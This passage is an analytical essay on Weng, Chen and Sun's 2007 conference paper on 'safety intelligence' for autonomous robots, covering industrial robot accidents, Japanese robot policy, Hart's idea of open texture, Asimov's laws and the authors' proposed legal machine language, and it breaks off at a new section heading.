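# "The Legal Crisis of Next Generation Robots: On Safety Intelligence" (Weng, Chen and Sun, 2007)

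## The 2007 paper and the robots it had in mind

*The Legal Crisis of Next Generation Robots* is a short conference paper on how the law should keep people safe from robots that act on their own. Its authors, Yueh-Hsuan Weng, Chien-Hsun Chen and Chuen-Tsai Sun, worked at National Chiao Tung University in Taiwan. They presented it at the eleventh International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law (ICAIL), at Stanford Law School from 4 to 8 June 2007. It appears on pages 205 to 209 of the proceedings.

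The authors argued that regulations for industrial robots "will no longer be effective" as robots become more capable of autonomous behaviour. They expected a "robot law" to develop as people and robots came to live side by side, and they thought "safety intelligence" was crucial to it. They later defined this term as restrictions built into a robot's artificial intelligence solely to keep its behaviour within safe limits.

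Weng is the author who stayed with the subject. According to Robohub's profile, *Yueh-Hsuan Weng*, he took a master's degree in computer science at National Chiao Tung and later a doctorate in law at Peking University. He is now an associate professor at Tohoku and Kyushu universities in Japan, and the 2007 paper is the earliest of the 43 that Tohoku University's *Details of the Researcher* lists under his name. His computing background may help to explain why a paper for a law conference proposed a partly technical solution.

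The full text is hard to find. Weng's publication list, hosted by Italy's National Research Council (CNR), links to free copies of two later texts on safety intelligence but not to a copy of this paper. This account of the 2007 argument therefore relies on the abstract, the list of 23 references and the authors' later texts, mainly a 2008 book chapter, *Safety Intelligence and Legal Machine Language*, and a 2009 journal article, *Toward the Human-Robot Co-Existence Society*.

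### How factories kept people safe

An industrial robot is a factory machine, usually an arm, that does fixed tasks. The Robot Policy Council (2006), a panel of academics and company executives advising Japan's industry ministry, explained that people stayed out of a robot's space while it ran automatically. Safety depended mostly on that rule, and after more than twenty years of practice the council regarded factory safety as well established.

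The exception was when a worker had to teach the robot a movement or adjust it, which meant standing within reach of the machine while its power was on. Factories gave special training for this work, and the council listed the accompanying hardware: emergency stop buttons, speed limits, and controls that move the robot only while someone holds a button down. One such device is a three-position switch that lets the robot move while the worker grips it moderately. The robot stops if the worker lets go or clenches the switch, because a startled person may do either.

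The death of Kenji Urada shows where the scheme was weakest. Urada, 37, did maintenance at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan. On 4 July 1981 he went to check a malfunctioning robot behind a safety barrier. Opening the barrier would have cut the robot's power, but he jumped over it and then, it seems, started the robot by accident. It pinned him against a neighbouring machine, and his colleagues did not know how to stop it. The public heard of the death only in December. The local labour standards bureau investigated and concluded that workers knew too little about the robots and that regulation of them was too weak. The plant removed the robot and put man-high fences around its other two, which was a sensible way to strengthen the separation between workers and robots in a factory.

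A similar accident happened in the United States three years later, in July 1984. A die-casting operator with fifteen years' experience walked into the working range of a running robot, presumably to clear scrap metal off the floor, and it pinned him against a steel safety pole. NIOSH, the US workplace safety institute, recorded in *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984) that he had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier. In both cases the robot was operating normally, and the danger arose because a person was standing where the safety scheme assumed nobody would be.

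In their 2009 article, Weng, Chen and Sun wrongly called Urada the first person on record to be killed by a robot. Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, had died almost two and a half years earlier, on 25 January 1979. Guinness World Records, in *First human killed by a robot*, and the Computer History Museum, in *What Happened on January 25th*, name him as the first. (In a 1987 appeal decision, Judge Sullivan of the Michigan Court of Appeals put the death on 26 January.) Williams had climbed into a storage rack because the plant's automatic parts-retrieval system was malfunctioning, though accounts differ on whether it was running slowly or giving false stock readings. A one-ton vehicle with a mechanical arm struck and killed him. His family argued that the machine had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, and in 1983 a jury ordered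 its manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, to pay them $10 million.

Although the machine that hit Williams was a cart on wheels and not a factory arm, it would probably count as a robot under the Japanese council's definition of one as an intelligent machine system with sensors, control and a drive. Sullivan also described the place as a "robotic storage area". The 2009 claim repeats an old mistake, as the news agency UPI had already given Urada the title in December 1981. Correcting it does not weaken the authors' argument. Williams may even be the better example for them, because the machine that killed him travelled through the same racks that a worker had to climb into when it went wrong.

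### What Japanese officials meant by a next generation robot

Weng, Chen and Sun took the term "next generation robot" from Japanese industrial policy. Japan's industry ministry described its vision for these robots in a 2004 report, and the Robot Policy Council followed with an interim report in 2005 and a final one in May 2006. The term covers two kinds of machine. One is a new sort of industrial robot that can handle more varied work and do it alongside employees. The other is the service robot, which cleans, guards, carries or helps with care in homes, hospitals and businesses. Both kinds have some autonomy and work around people.

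The jobs the council wanted developers to tackle illustrate this better than the definition does. A robot behind a fence could do none of them. The council asked for a robot that could share a workstation with a human assembler, and one that could clear restaurant tables and put away laundry. It also wanted one that could work out what an elderly person wanted and run simple errands, and one that could carry specimens and medicines around a hospital while avoiding people in the corridors.

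A planning paper published by Japan's Cabinet Office in December 2005 set out a progression toward more independent robots. The first would do one job, such as cleaning or security. The next would autonomously carry out a particular task for a particular person, such as care work. The last would judge the people and surroundings for themselves and carry out many different tasks. The robots in the 2007 abstract, which "adapt to complex environments and interact with humans", plainly belong to this last stage.

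According to the authors' 2009 article, the officials also graded danger as low, middle or high, depending on how much contact a robot had with people. The council's 2006 report contains more detailed questions along the same lines: whether the robot works apart from people or among them, whether it is in constant contact with them if it works among them, whether its users are trained specialists or anybody at all, and whether the user can change how it moves. Factory robots had nearly always worked apart from people, so the other questions rarely came up.

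The council found no established safety standard for non-industrial robots anywhere in the world. When a Japanese non-profit institute assessed a service robot in 2005, it had no precedent to follow, so it consulted German research and certification bodies and issued an expert opinion instead of a certificate. The largest trial so far had been the 2005 World Expo in Aichi, where cleaning, security, childcare and reception robots and an intelligent wheelchair worked among the visitors. A committee reviewed a safety specification for the robots, staff monitored the risks that design could not remove, and the makers carried insurance. There were no robot accidents during the six months. That is encouraging, though an exhibition with attendants on hand is very different from a home.

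Two of the council's judgments fit poorly with the 2007 paper. The first is that sensors and software that detect danger make an accident less likely but do not count as the parts that secure safety. The council wanted makers to start with the physical design, by removing a hazard or using less energy, and then add protective measures for any remaining risk. It noted that makers in Europe who wanted to rely on such sensors or software had to meet a separate reliability standard for them. Safety intelligence depends on software much more than the council's approach did, and the engineers who advised the ministry would have wanted proof that the software was reliable enough.

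The council's other judgment bears on the word "crisis". It thought that, within Japan, makers of service robots faced about the same risk of lawsuits as makers of household appliances, ordinary machinery or cars. It also saw open problems, since these robots move about by themselves, nobody had settled on a standard way to operate them, and their definition and classification were unclear. It wanted to resolve these problems over time through trials, accident data and case law. Weng and his co-authors took a darker view of much the same situation, but the council's calmer view was reasonable in 2006, when so few of the robots existed.

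Still, others also thought that the rules had fallen behind. The council had called for safety guidelines for next generation robots, and in 2007 officials were discussing a 60-page draft, which the website Conscious Robots described in *The Safe Performance of Robots*. Factory engineers had a different complaint. In *Rules of collaboration*, a trade magazine article from that November, Bury (2007) described "outmoded safety standards" that stopped people and robots from working together on the plant floor, which was what manufacturers now wanted to sell. The two complaints fit together because a rule of separation protects people as long as everyone obeys it, but offers little once the robot is meant to be near them.

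### The forecasts, and how they look now

The sense of urgency came from forecasts. In the 2009 article, the authors wrote that officials, above all in Japan and South Korea, expected people to share society with robots by about 2030. South Korea's government aimed to have a robot in every home by 2020. The 2007 abstract made a slightly more careful forecast that next generation robots would become "increasingly visible" in many kinds of human service over the next two decades, until 2027.

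The council repeated a forecast that Japan's robot market would grow from about 0.5 trillion yen to 1.8 trillion in 2010 and 6.2 trillion in 2025. Manufacturing accounted for only 1.4 trillion of the 2025 figure, robots for daily life for 3.3 trillion, and medicine, care and public services for most of the rest. Yet the council put the market for non-industrial robots at the time at around 7 billion yen, so that market had to grow nearly seven-hundredfold in about twenty years to meet the forecast. The breakdown came from a 2001 study by the robot makers' own trade association, so it may not have been a cautious estimate.

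The target year has passed, and Japanese officials and manufacturers still write about the spread of robots as something yet to be achieved. The industry ministry's briefing on future robot policy (2025) is about getting robots into smaller regional firms, many of them manufacturers. The ministry named two obstacles: robots' hardware and software are so tightly integrated that the robots are hard to adapt to varied needs, and the firms lack the knowledge to introduce and use them. In its *Robot Industry Vision 2050* (2025), the Japan Robot Association reported steady progress in manufacturing but described the wider spread of robots through society as still to come. South Korea missed its target date for having a robot in every home.

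None of this refutes the 2007 argument that if robots come to work among people, rules that depend on keeping the two apart will not protect anyone. That holds whether the robots arrive in 2025 or 2045. The delay does weaken the claim that the problem was urgent, because lawmakers had more time than the authors expected to learn from real machines before choosing a remedy.

It has also changed Japan's aims. In its robot action plan (2023), the state technology agency NEDO counted more than thirty joint public and private development projects since 2015, but still found a gap between the robots and the needs of the places meant to use them. Part of the response, since 2019, has been to make those places "robot-friendly" by fitting buildings and working routines to the machines. Weng and his co-authors had assumed that robots would have to cope with human surroundings as they found them. Their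 worry about unpredictable encounters there, which they later called open-texture risk, depends on that assumption. A hospital that rearranges its corridors and lifts for a delivery robot removes some of that unpredictability in advance, much as factories did with fences, but people in the hospital still share the space with the robot.

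## Why factory rules would fail, and what safety intelligence was meant to do

Weng and colleagues begin their case against the factory rules with a change in what robots can do. In the 2007 abstract, they wrote that robot design had advanced from "action intelligence" to "autonomous intelligence". They explained in a 2009 article that a robot with action intelligence coordinates its movements with what it senses. One with autonomous intelligence also recognises patterns, plans and adapts, although it has no abstract thought or self-awareness. The argument therefore applies even to robots that don't resemble people, such as a machine that can find its own way around a chair somebody has moved.

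The next steps of the argument come from the 2009 article, since the 2007 abstract contains only the starting point and the conclusion. A factory standard matches a fixed mechanism to an approved level of safety. A robot that adapts to people has no fixed list of motions to assess, so some of its risk remains undetermined however careful the assessors are. The 2009 article calls this open-texture risk and credits the idea to the 2007 paper.

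### What a factory standard could check

A good test of this is ISO 10218-1, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a year before the Stanford conference. *Robots for industrial environments* (2006) listed the hazards robots can present and required a search for any others. The risk assessment had to consider, among other things, unexpected start-up, people approaching from any direction, failures in the control system and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Like Japan's Robot Policy Council, ISO put design ahead of safeguards. It put warnings and training last.

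Much of this relies on the robot doing the same thing every time. ISO described the control programme, which defines what the robot can do, as fixed and not normally changed by the user. The user adds a task programme for the particular job, and someone can then run it to confirm the robot's path. If nobody changes the programme, the path should stay the same. Engineers can also guard against some unpredictable motion. When certain joints of an arm line up, the arm can move in ways and at speeds that nobody intended, but engineers know which positions cause this.

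A robot that chooses its route from what it sees may never take the same path twice, so a successful test run is only a sample of what it might do. People make testing harder because they react to the robot and it reacts to them. This is the paper's strongest argument, and I think it is right about any safety case that depends on checking motions one by one.

But factory safety never depended on that alone. ISO also provided for limits that apply whatever the task programme contains. Limiting devices that work independently of the programme stop the arm at a set boundary. In reduced-speed mode the robot moves at no more than 250 millimetres a second, which gives a person time to step back or stop it. An assessor can judge limits like these without a list of motions, and an adaptive robot can have them too. Factory rules had also begun to move beyond separating people from robots before the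 2007 paper appeared. The 2006 standard had requirements for "collaborative operation", in which a specially designed robot works directly with a person in a defined workspace.

The standard's scope is another problem for the abstract's claim. ISO excluded healthcare robots, service robots and consumer products, though it allowed that the standard's principles might be useful for them. The standard could hardly stop being effective for robots it had never covered, so the claim, read literally, fits the new industrial robots that work beside employees. For service robots, the problem was the lack of a standard, which the council had already pointed out. The claim is easier to defend if it means that the factory method would not transfer well to homes and hospitals.

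### Vehicles in the park

The 2007 paper's reference list includes a law journal article by David Lyons, *Open Texture and the Possibility of Legal Interpretation* (1999), though the abstract does not mention open texture. *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* (Bix, 1991) traces the term to the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who argued in the 1940s that no definition can rule out every possible doubt. For example, chemists might one day find an element that reacts like gold but gives off a new kind of radiation, and the present meaning of "gold" would not settle whether to call it gold.

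The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the term into law in "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*. His example is a rule that no vehicle may enter a park. The rule plainly covers cars, buses and motorcycles, but it is much less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. A dictionary will not help much, so whoever applies the rule has to ask whether the doubtful case is close enough to the clear ones in the ways that matter. Hart thought the answer was in effect a choice.

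Hart gave two reasons why lawmakers cannot avoid this. They do not know every combination of facts that the future will bring, which he called ignorance of fact. They also have not decided what they want in cases they never thought of, which he called indeterminacy of aim. The people who banned vehicles had chosen peace and quiet over cars, but had not considered whether peace and quiet also mattered more than the pleasure of children in toy cars.

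Hart also described a world where neither problem would arise. It would have a finite number of features, people would know all the ways these could combine, and a rule could settle every case in advance. Hart said that this is plainly not our world. A fenced factory cell comes fairly close to it, though, because the fence keeps out most of the facts that nobody planned for. A robot that leaves the cell has to deal with those facts, which seems to me the best reason to take the paper's borrowing from Hart seriously.

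The 2009 article extended the idea from words to physical situations. Just as a legal word has a clear core and uncertain edges, a robot will have encounters its makers foresaw and others they did not. *Living Safely with Robots, Beyond Asimov's Laws* (2009), a feature on the article by the science news site PhysOrg, defined open-texture risk as "risk occurring from unpredictable interactions in unstructured environments".

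### How far the analogy goes

Vague wording and unpredictable surroundings are different problems. A park keeper looking at a toy car has all the facts he needs, but he may not know whether the rule covers it, and a better definition would help him. A robot about to turn a corner into somebody's wheelchair may have a clear rule against hitting people but has not detected the wheelchair, so it would need a better sensor instead.

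PhysOrg's example of open-texture risk was the difficulty of getting robots to understand the nuances of human language. That difficulty is real, but it is a different problem, since a robot that understood English perfectly could still fail to notice a child running out of the kitchen.

Legal scholars have also questioned how widely the term "open texture" applies. Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, points out that Waismann's German phrase means "porosity of concepts". The English term leaves out the word "concepts", and Thornton argues that this has encouraged writers to use it for things it was never about. Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, rejects the claim that law has an open texture beyond that of the language in which its rules are written. Since extending the idea from language to law is disputed, applying it to a hospital corridor needs some defence.

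In Hart's own text, ignorance of fact is a problem of foresight that would remain even if every word were precise. Bix reads Hart as mainly making a policy argument about how people should apply rules, with the nature of language playing a smaller part. On that reading, lawmakers and robot designers share a problem, because both try to specify conduct in advance and will miss cases. *Robo-ethics paper and Open-Texture Risk*, a Foresight Institute blog comment on the 2009 article, likewise observed that lawyers had realised well before robotics researchers that nobody can precisely specify actions in the real world. The analogy between law and robot design works if it is about the limits of foresight.

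It works less well as a guide to the remedy. Hart thought open texture was useful because it lets people apply an old rule sensibly to a new problem. Doing so takes time and judgment. A court can take months to hear both sides, but a robot holding a patient has perhaps a second to decide.

Hart also warned against making rules too rigid, since lawmakers would then be deciding future cases "in the dark". Restrictions built into a robot carry the same risk. Hart thought firm rules worked where one consideration nearly always outweighs the rest, as with the rule against killing. Where circumstances vary more, the law often relies on a standard such as reasonable care. A driver should normally stop, look and listen where he expects traffic, but Hart noted that this could do great harm if he had a man bleeding to death in the car. By the same reasoning, built-in restrictions should work well when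 one danger dominates, such as crushing somebody, but badly when the robot has to weigh one injury against another.

### Where safety intelligence fits

Under the 2009 definition, safety intelligence is a set of restrictions whose only purpose is safety. The rest of the robot's intelligence does the job, and the restrictions limit how. In the abstract of their 2008 chapter, Weng and colleagues presented the concept as a way to address open-texture risk. In 2007 they had called it "one of several robot sociability problems", which makes it sound more like a research subject than a finished solution.

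The paper's scheme also includes pre-safety rules, which apply before harm occurs and cover design standards and risk assessment. Post-safety rules apply after harm and include insurance and product liability, the law that makes producers pay for harm caused by defective products. Safety intelligence fits between the two, operating while the robot is working, after the designers have finished and before anyone has been hurt.

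When he spoke to PhysOrg, Chen divided the subject a little differently, into the safety intelligence inside the robot, the way robots and people operate together, and legal controls on the robot's use and code. His version leaves more room for what people do around the robot. It would cover training a nurse to keep clear of a moving arm, the kind of training that had always been part of factory safety.

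Existing law remains useful. The 2007 abstract criticises only the industrial-robot regulations and does not mention product liability. The 2009 article keeps liability for the accidents that still happen. Safety intelligence was meant to reduce the number of cases that reach the courts, not to replace the courts.

### An illustration: the patient who twists

Suppose a care robot is lifting a patient from a bed into a wheelchair when the patient suddenly twists to one side. (This example is an illustration and does not come from the authors.)

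The maker did the pre-safety work long before this lift. It could foresee that patients move, so it gave the robot wide padded arms and a low top speed, and tested it with weighted dummies that shifted during the lift. The maker had to look beyond the main factory standard for guidance, because the 2006 edition excluded healthcare and ISO (2025) still excludes lifting people. The tests covered many twists, but not this one, in which the patient is unusually light and has an arm caught in the blanket.

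A factory robot usually stops when something goes wrong. Stopping is nearly always safe when the robot is behind a fence, but if it is holding a patient, the patient may slide out of its arms. A strict limit on force does not solve the problem either, because the robot needs enough force to hold up an adult.

With safety intelligence, the robot would sense that the weight has shifted, and its restrictions would override the task. It must not lift any higher or grip beyond a certain pressure, and it must lower the patient towards the nearest support. These restrictions can conflict, because the grip that prevents a fall may break a frail patient's rib. Better sensors would give the robot more information about the patient's position, but someone still has to decide how much risk of a broken rib is acceptable to prevent a fall. This is Hart's indeterminacy of aim, and an engineer has to settle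 it in advance, without knowing the patient.

If the patient is injured anyway, the post-safety rules apply. Insurance may cover the costs, and a court may have to decide whether the robot was defective and how to divide responsibility between the maker and the hospital. In 2009, PhysOrg described that division as unsettled and listed the designer, the manufacturer, the user and even the robot among the candidates.

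### A purpose without a test

The restrictions in this example are invented, and they make safety intelligence look more definite than it was. "The Legal Crisis of Next Generation Robots: On Safety Intelligence" defined the concept by its purpose, without giving a mechanism for achieving that purpose or a test for whether a robot has achieved it. A simple force limiter and a program that reasons about possible injuries would both satisfy the definition, but the program would be far harder to check. PhysOrg's list of questions still facing regulators included whether to program robots with safety rules or give them the ability to reason about safety.

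The ISO factory standard was much more definite than safety intelligence. It gave makers a speed in millimetres per second and suggested ways to verify its requirements, such as measurement, practical tests and analysis of circuit diagrams, so a robot could be found to fail them. A regulator who wanted to require safety intelligence in 2007 or 2009 would have had nothing comparable to put in the regulation. Weng, Chen and Sun's 2008 proposal for a "legal machine language" was partly an attempt to supply a mechanism.

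A deeper difficulty is that a restriction only helps if the robot can recognise when it applies. To follow a restriction against gripping a person too hard, the robot must tell the person from the blanket and know how hard is too hard for that patient. Hart noticed something similar about rules for interpreting other rules, which need interpreting themselves because they also contain general words. The Foresight Institute comment argued that a formal system needs common sense to fill such gaps, and called this "the hard problem of AI itself".

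Its example was a man who leaves a dime on a lunch counter as a tip. The next customer slides the dime to his own place and leaves it there as his own tip. The waitress still gets the dime, and the second man never picked it up and didn't have to tip, yet it seems obvious that he stole something. A list of restrictions could easily miss a case like that.

Weng, Chen and Sun could reply that safety intelligence does not need to understand everything. A restriction that always lowers the patient when the load shifts is crude, but it is much simpler than the system that plans the lift, and engineers could test it more thoroughly. I find this the most promising version of the idea because it would give assessors a fixed part to examine inside a robot whose other behaviour they cannot list in advance. The definition allows such a simple restriction, but it also allows a safety system as complicated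 and unpredictable as the robot it is meant to restrain.

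## What the authors kept and added in 2008 and 2009

Weng, Chen and Sun expanded their five-page paper into a book chapter in 2008, and in 2009 they published a 16-page article in the *International Journal of Social Robotics*. Their reference list grew from 23 items in 2007 to 95 in 2009. Much of that growth comes from the article's greater length, since references per page rose only from about five to about six.

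The 2007 reference list already includes the Japanese ministry reports, Lyons's article on open texture, and the work of Isaac Asimov, the science fiction writer whose robots obey three laws. The 2007 abstract mentions neither open texture nor Asimov, but the list suggests that both were in the paper from the start, though it doesn't show how much space they got.

Several names that matter in 2009 are missing from the 2007 list, including Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar known for the phrase "code is law", and Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who wanted to build ethical limits into armed robots. They supplied the main ideas behind the 2009 version of "legal machine language", the authors' proposal to put safety norms into a robot's code and reflexes, so the authors probably worked it out after the Stanford conference. Arkin's paper came out only in 2008, but Lessig's book had been available since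 1999, so either the authors had not yet connected it with robot safety or they had no room for it. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson is also new in 2009, as are Michael Nagenborg and Peter Asaro, who wrote about regulating robots and responsibility for the harm they cause.

Weng and colleagues became more sceptical of Asimov's laws in 2009 and less so by 2019. In the 2008 abstract, they doubted that the laws "will be a suitable foundation" for making robots into moral agents. In the 2009 abstract, which the Foresight Institute reprinted, they doubted that a model based on the laws "can ever be" one. When they republished the chapter in 2019, in a volume honouring the legal theorist Hajime Yoshino, they doubted only that such a model was "sufficient". The 2019 abstract also repeats the 2008 warning about the impending release of "tens of thousands of robots" into workplaces and homes.

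### Three questions about Asimov's laws

Asimov introduced the laws in his 1942 story "Runaround". A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the others. In 1985 he added a law above the rest to protect humanity. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), a paper on written rules for robots that can follow language, includes both versions among its examples.

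Weng told PhysOrg, in *Living Safely with Robots, Beyond Asimov's Laws*, that people have used natural language for legal affairs for two thousand years, so Asimov could easily carry legal language over into fiction. A novelist can assume that the robot understands what a law says. In 2009 the authors raised three questions about using natural language to govern real robots, under the headings machine meta-ethics, formality and regulation.

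Machine meta-ethics covers what it would mean for a machine to act ethically, and whether the machine itself would deserve moral consideration. Anderson had approached this through Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man". In it, two men plan to take apart a robot called Andrew for fun. If they order him not to resist, he has to comply, because Asimov's laws rank obedience above self-protection. Anderson thought this plainly wrong if Andrew has moral standing. She rejected the laws even if he has none, partly because people who get used to abusing something so like a person may treat each other worse.

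The formality question concerns the gap between an ordinary sentence and something a machine can act on. In the authors' example, a robot that must prevent harm sees someone bleeding and has to know whether the cause is surgery or violence. If it treats all bleeding as harm, it may try to take the scalpel from a surgeon. If it ignores people with blades, it may stand by during a stabbing. An exception for operating theatres would help, but a paramedic may have to cut someone in the street, and an attacker may strike in a hospital. People handle such cases by understanding what the person with the blade is trying to do. A robot with only autonomous intelligence cannot do that because it lacks abstract thought.

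Rules like Asimov's may also be unable to govern a robot with human-based intelligence, the authors' term for human-like abstract thought, possibly with self-awareness. Such a robot could understand the laws well enough to argue about them. Chen raised a more immediate problem when he told PhysOrg that the laws served a literary purpose, and that their ambiguity leaves the responsibilities of developers, owners and governments unclear. His objection seems more useful, because the laws give duties only to the robot and don't establish whom an injured person could sue.

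In the article's summary, the authors wrote that all three reasons concern robots with human-based intelligence. That is a mistake, because the formality problem arises for robots that lack it. The authors also recommended banning robots with human-based intelligence, so if all their objections concerned such robots, they would have no case against using Asimov's laws in the robots they were willing to allow. The blood example gives them that case. It is also the strongest of the three objections, because it applies to machines that people were actually building.

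### The dog that disobeys

The authors distinguished two types of artificial ethics. In Type 1, a robot's values come entirely from people, while in Type 2 the robot combines human values with some of its own. They used the guide dog to explain why the distinction matters. A guide dog normally obeys its owner, but it will refuse an order to step off the kerb in front of a car, which trainers call intelligent disobedience.

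The dog puts its owner's safety above the owner's orders, just as Asimov's First Law ranks above the Second, without understanding either law. That is encouraging for anyone who wants safe behaviour from a machine that can't reason about morality. But the dog's behaviour took selective breeding and long training, and it learns to refuse orders only in a fairly narrow range of situations.

A robot that copied the dog would seem to need only Type 1 ethics, because the refusal serves the owner. Type 2 would apply if the robot also refused for its own sake. An observer may struggle to tell which reason is behind a refusal. A care robot that won't carry a patient down wet steps may be protecting the patient or its own motors. A regulator who allowed only Type 1 would have to examine the robot's internal workings to enforce the rule. PhysOrg listed the choice between purely human values and a mixture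 as one that regulators still had to make.

### Legal machine language

Weng and colleagues first proposed their alternative to Asimov in the 2008 chapter. It was a legal machine language that would use "non-verbal information from robot sensors and actuators" to protect both people and robots. Roboticists would have to design a "biomorphic nerve reflex system" for it, modelled on the nerves of living things, and legal scholars would have to define the safety content.

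A person who touches a hot pan pulls their hand away before feeling pain, because the signal takes a short route through the spinal cord. A robot could have a similar short route. If a sensor in its hand measures too much pressure, the motors loosen the grip at once, without waiting for the software that plans the robot's task. The robot can do this without interpreting the word "harm", because it only has to compare the pressure with a set limit. A lawyer would help decide what limit is acceptable, and an engineer would make sure the hand stays within it.

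By 2009 the idea had broadened. Chen told PhysOrg that it combined "Code is Law" with "Embedded Ethics". The first phrase comes from Lessig, who argued that software controls what people do online much as law does, and often more effectively. Weng and his co-authors wanted safety rules for robots to work like an engine's speed limiter, which a driver can't override, rather than a posted speed limit, which a driver can ignore.

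Embedded ethics comes from Arkin's work on military robots. His design checks a proposed use of lethal force against the laws of war and the rules for the mission, and blocks the action if it breaks them. *The Legal Challenges of Networked Robotics* (Weng and Zhao, 2012) still cited Arkin when it extended safety intelligence to networked robots.

Arkin's design requires much more interpretation than a reflex that responds to a pressure reading. To apply the laws of war, a robot must recognise a hospital or a surrendering soldier, and then work out whether an attack would be proportionate. Calling both the reflex and Arkin's design legal machine language makes the term as vague as safety intelligence, whose definition also allowed anything from a simple limiter to a complicated reasoning program. The authors seem to have wanted a system as simple as a reflex that could do as much as Arkin's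 design.

Their other model was flocking. Birds in a large flock rarely collide, though no bird is in charge and none reasons about the others' safety. The computer graphics researcher Craig Reynolds reproduced the effect in 1987 with simulated birds that followed three rules: avoid crowding neighbours, match their speed and direction, and stay near them. The authors took flocking as evidence that safe interaction does not require moral reasoning.

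That is true of flocks, and it should be true of delivery robots sharing a warehouse. Every bird in a flock follows the same rules, so each can rely on the others to keep their distance. People are harder to account for, since a child in a corridor may run straight at a robot to see what it does. The rules also address almost no danger except collision. A robot that lifts patients has to touch them, so it can't protect them by keeping its distance.

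### Where the vagueness goes

PhysOrg reported that the authors meant legal machine language to resolve the problems of open-texture risk, the risk from encounters that nobody foresaw. Using sensor readings instead of words removes the risk that a robot will misread a sentence. But someone still has to decide which readings count as danger, and that decision can be as uncertain as the meaning of the word it replaced.

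Nick Szabo, a computer scientist with legal training, ran into this problem in *robot law* (2006), a blog post that proposed a legal system for a contest between robots. He matched each kind of legal wrong to a sensor. Battery, the legal term for unlawful touching, would involve a touch sensor on the robot's surface, and trespass would involve laser beams around a robot's territory. This is close to legal machine language. But even for a contest with no people in it, Szabo had to add that a touch counts as battery only if the movement behind it was "probably not accidental", since robots in a crowded space will bump into each other. A touch sensor cannot detect whether a movement was accidental, so the first item on his list still required the judgement that he had tried to replace with hardware.

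In *Molecular Robots Obeying Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics* (2017), Kaminka and colleagues designed molecular robots that would check every possible move, including doing nothing, against the three laws and discard any that broke one. They accepted that harm is abstract in general, and looked for chemical signs of it instead. One sign is the presence outside cells of ATP, a molecule that carries energy inside them. Another is a substance that appears on the surface of cells beginning to die.

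This is good evidence that a machine can follow a version of Asimov's laws without understanding language, which weakens the authors' contrast between his laws and their own proposal. The difficult cases are now those where the definite chemical test disagrees with the vague word it replaced. For example, a surgeon's cut breaks cells open and releases ATP just as an attacker's does, so a robot that relied on this sign would still confuse surgery with violence.

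Reflexes can also conflict with each other. In "Runaround", a robot on Mercury goes to fetch selenium from a pool that is dangerous to it. Its owners gave the order casually and built it with an unusually strong drive to protect itself, so it ends up circling the pool at the distance where the law to obey orders and the law to protect itself balance. The robot gets stuck because the laws conflict, not because their wording is vague. A care robot could get stuck in much the same way between holding on to a twisting patient and sparing the patient's ribs.

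So legal machine language mostly moves open-texture risk into perception and code. This is still worthwhile for dangers that a sensor can measure directly, such as pressure, speed and heat, because people can then argue about a known number before anyone gets hurt. When the danger depends on what somebody intends, as in the blood example, a sensor reading may give a definite but wrong answer. According to the Foresight Institute comment on the 2009 article, such systems should be as simple as possible, because the main worry for a long time would be whether they worked as intended. That advice favours the 2008 reflexes over Arkin's approach.

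Lessig's phrase was partly a warning that programmers can end up making law without the public noticing. The 2008 plan partly addresses this by reserving the safety content for legal scholars. In practice, though, an engineer would have to turn "do not hurt the patient" into hundreds of settings, and would make many of the real choices in doing so.

### A third kind of existence, and a ban

The authors also wanted a new legal status for robots. They borrowed the category from Shuji Hashimoto, a roboticist at Waseda University in Tokyo, who called living things the first existence and non-living things the second. Robots would be a "third existence", which resembles living things in appearance and behaviour but is not self-aware. The law treats robots as property, and the authors believed the new category would make it simpler to distribute responsibility after an accident.

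The category seems unable to do that by itself. Courts already divide responsibility for accidents that involve property. Lawmakers could, for instance, make a robot's owner pay first and let the owner claim from the maker, without settling what kind of existence a robot has. They would need to define which robots the rule covered, but resemblance to living things is a poor test for safety. A bare mechanical arm that lifts patients might fail it, though the arm can do far more damage than a toy dog, which passes easily.

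The status also fits awkwardly with the 2008 chapter, because third existence robots are not self-aware, yet in that chapter the authors asked legal scholars to define safety content for robots with a certain degree of "self-awareness". In 2019 they changed this to "limited" self-awareness. They may have meant only that a robot keeps track of its own body and condition, which many machines do, but the quotation marks don't make this clear.

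Robots with human-based intelligence would fall outside the third existence, and the authors leaned towards prohibiting them. According to PhysOrg, a growing number of researchers agreed, because such robots might cause many problems and nobody needed them. Robotics had aimed to make useful tools rather than imitation people.

Weng's reasons in the interview were mainly about law. He asked whether people should give robots legal status and rights if robots could one day interpret human legal language exactly. He imagined robot lawyers and judges working alongside human ones, and a human legal system that had to become a joint one. Robots might learn kindness from people, but also "deceit, hypocrisy, and greed". He thought it might be better to keep robots at a distance from the human legal system, and that a legal machine language they obeyed without understanding would help.

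Weng conflated understanding the law with having interests that rights would protect. A machine could read a law accurately without having any such interests. His worry about rights is really about self-awareness, and keeping language away from robots is an indirect way to prevent that. It could also make them less safe. PhysOrg described the proposal as preventing robots from understanding human language in general, and a care robot that can't understand "stop, that hurts" would miss one of the best warnings it could get. Weng's own words were narrower and concerned legal language. Under that restriction the robot could still understand its patient, but every spoken instruction would raise the formality problem again.

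The proposed ban also has a definition problem. PhysOrg noted that researchers had no agreed definition of human intelligence, and so little agreement on what human-based intelligence would be. Most of them still expected it to arrive through machines that learn and adapt without explicitly programmed rules. If they were right, a maker might break the ban unintentionally by training a robot to do its job better. The authors offered no test that inspectors could use to tell when this had happened.

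## Other views of robot law, and the record since 2007

Weng, Chen and Sun rely on the robot itself for much of its safety. Several writers of the same period disagreed with this approach because people design a robot, sell it and decide where to use it.

### Rules for the people around the robot

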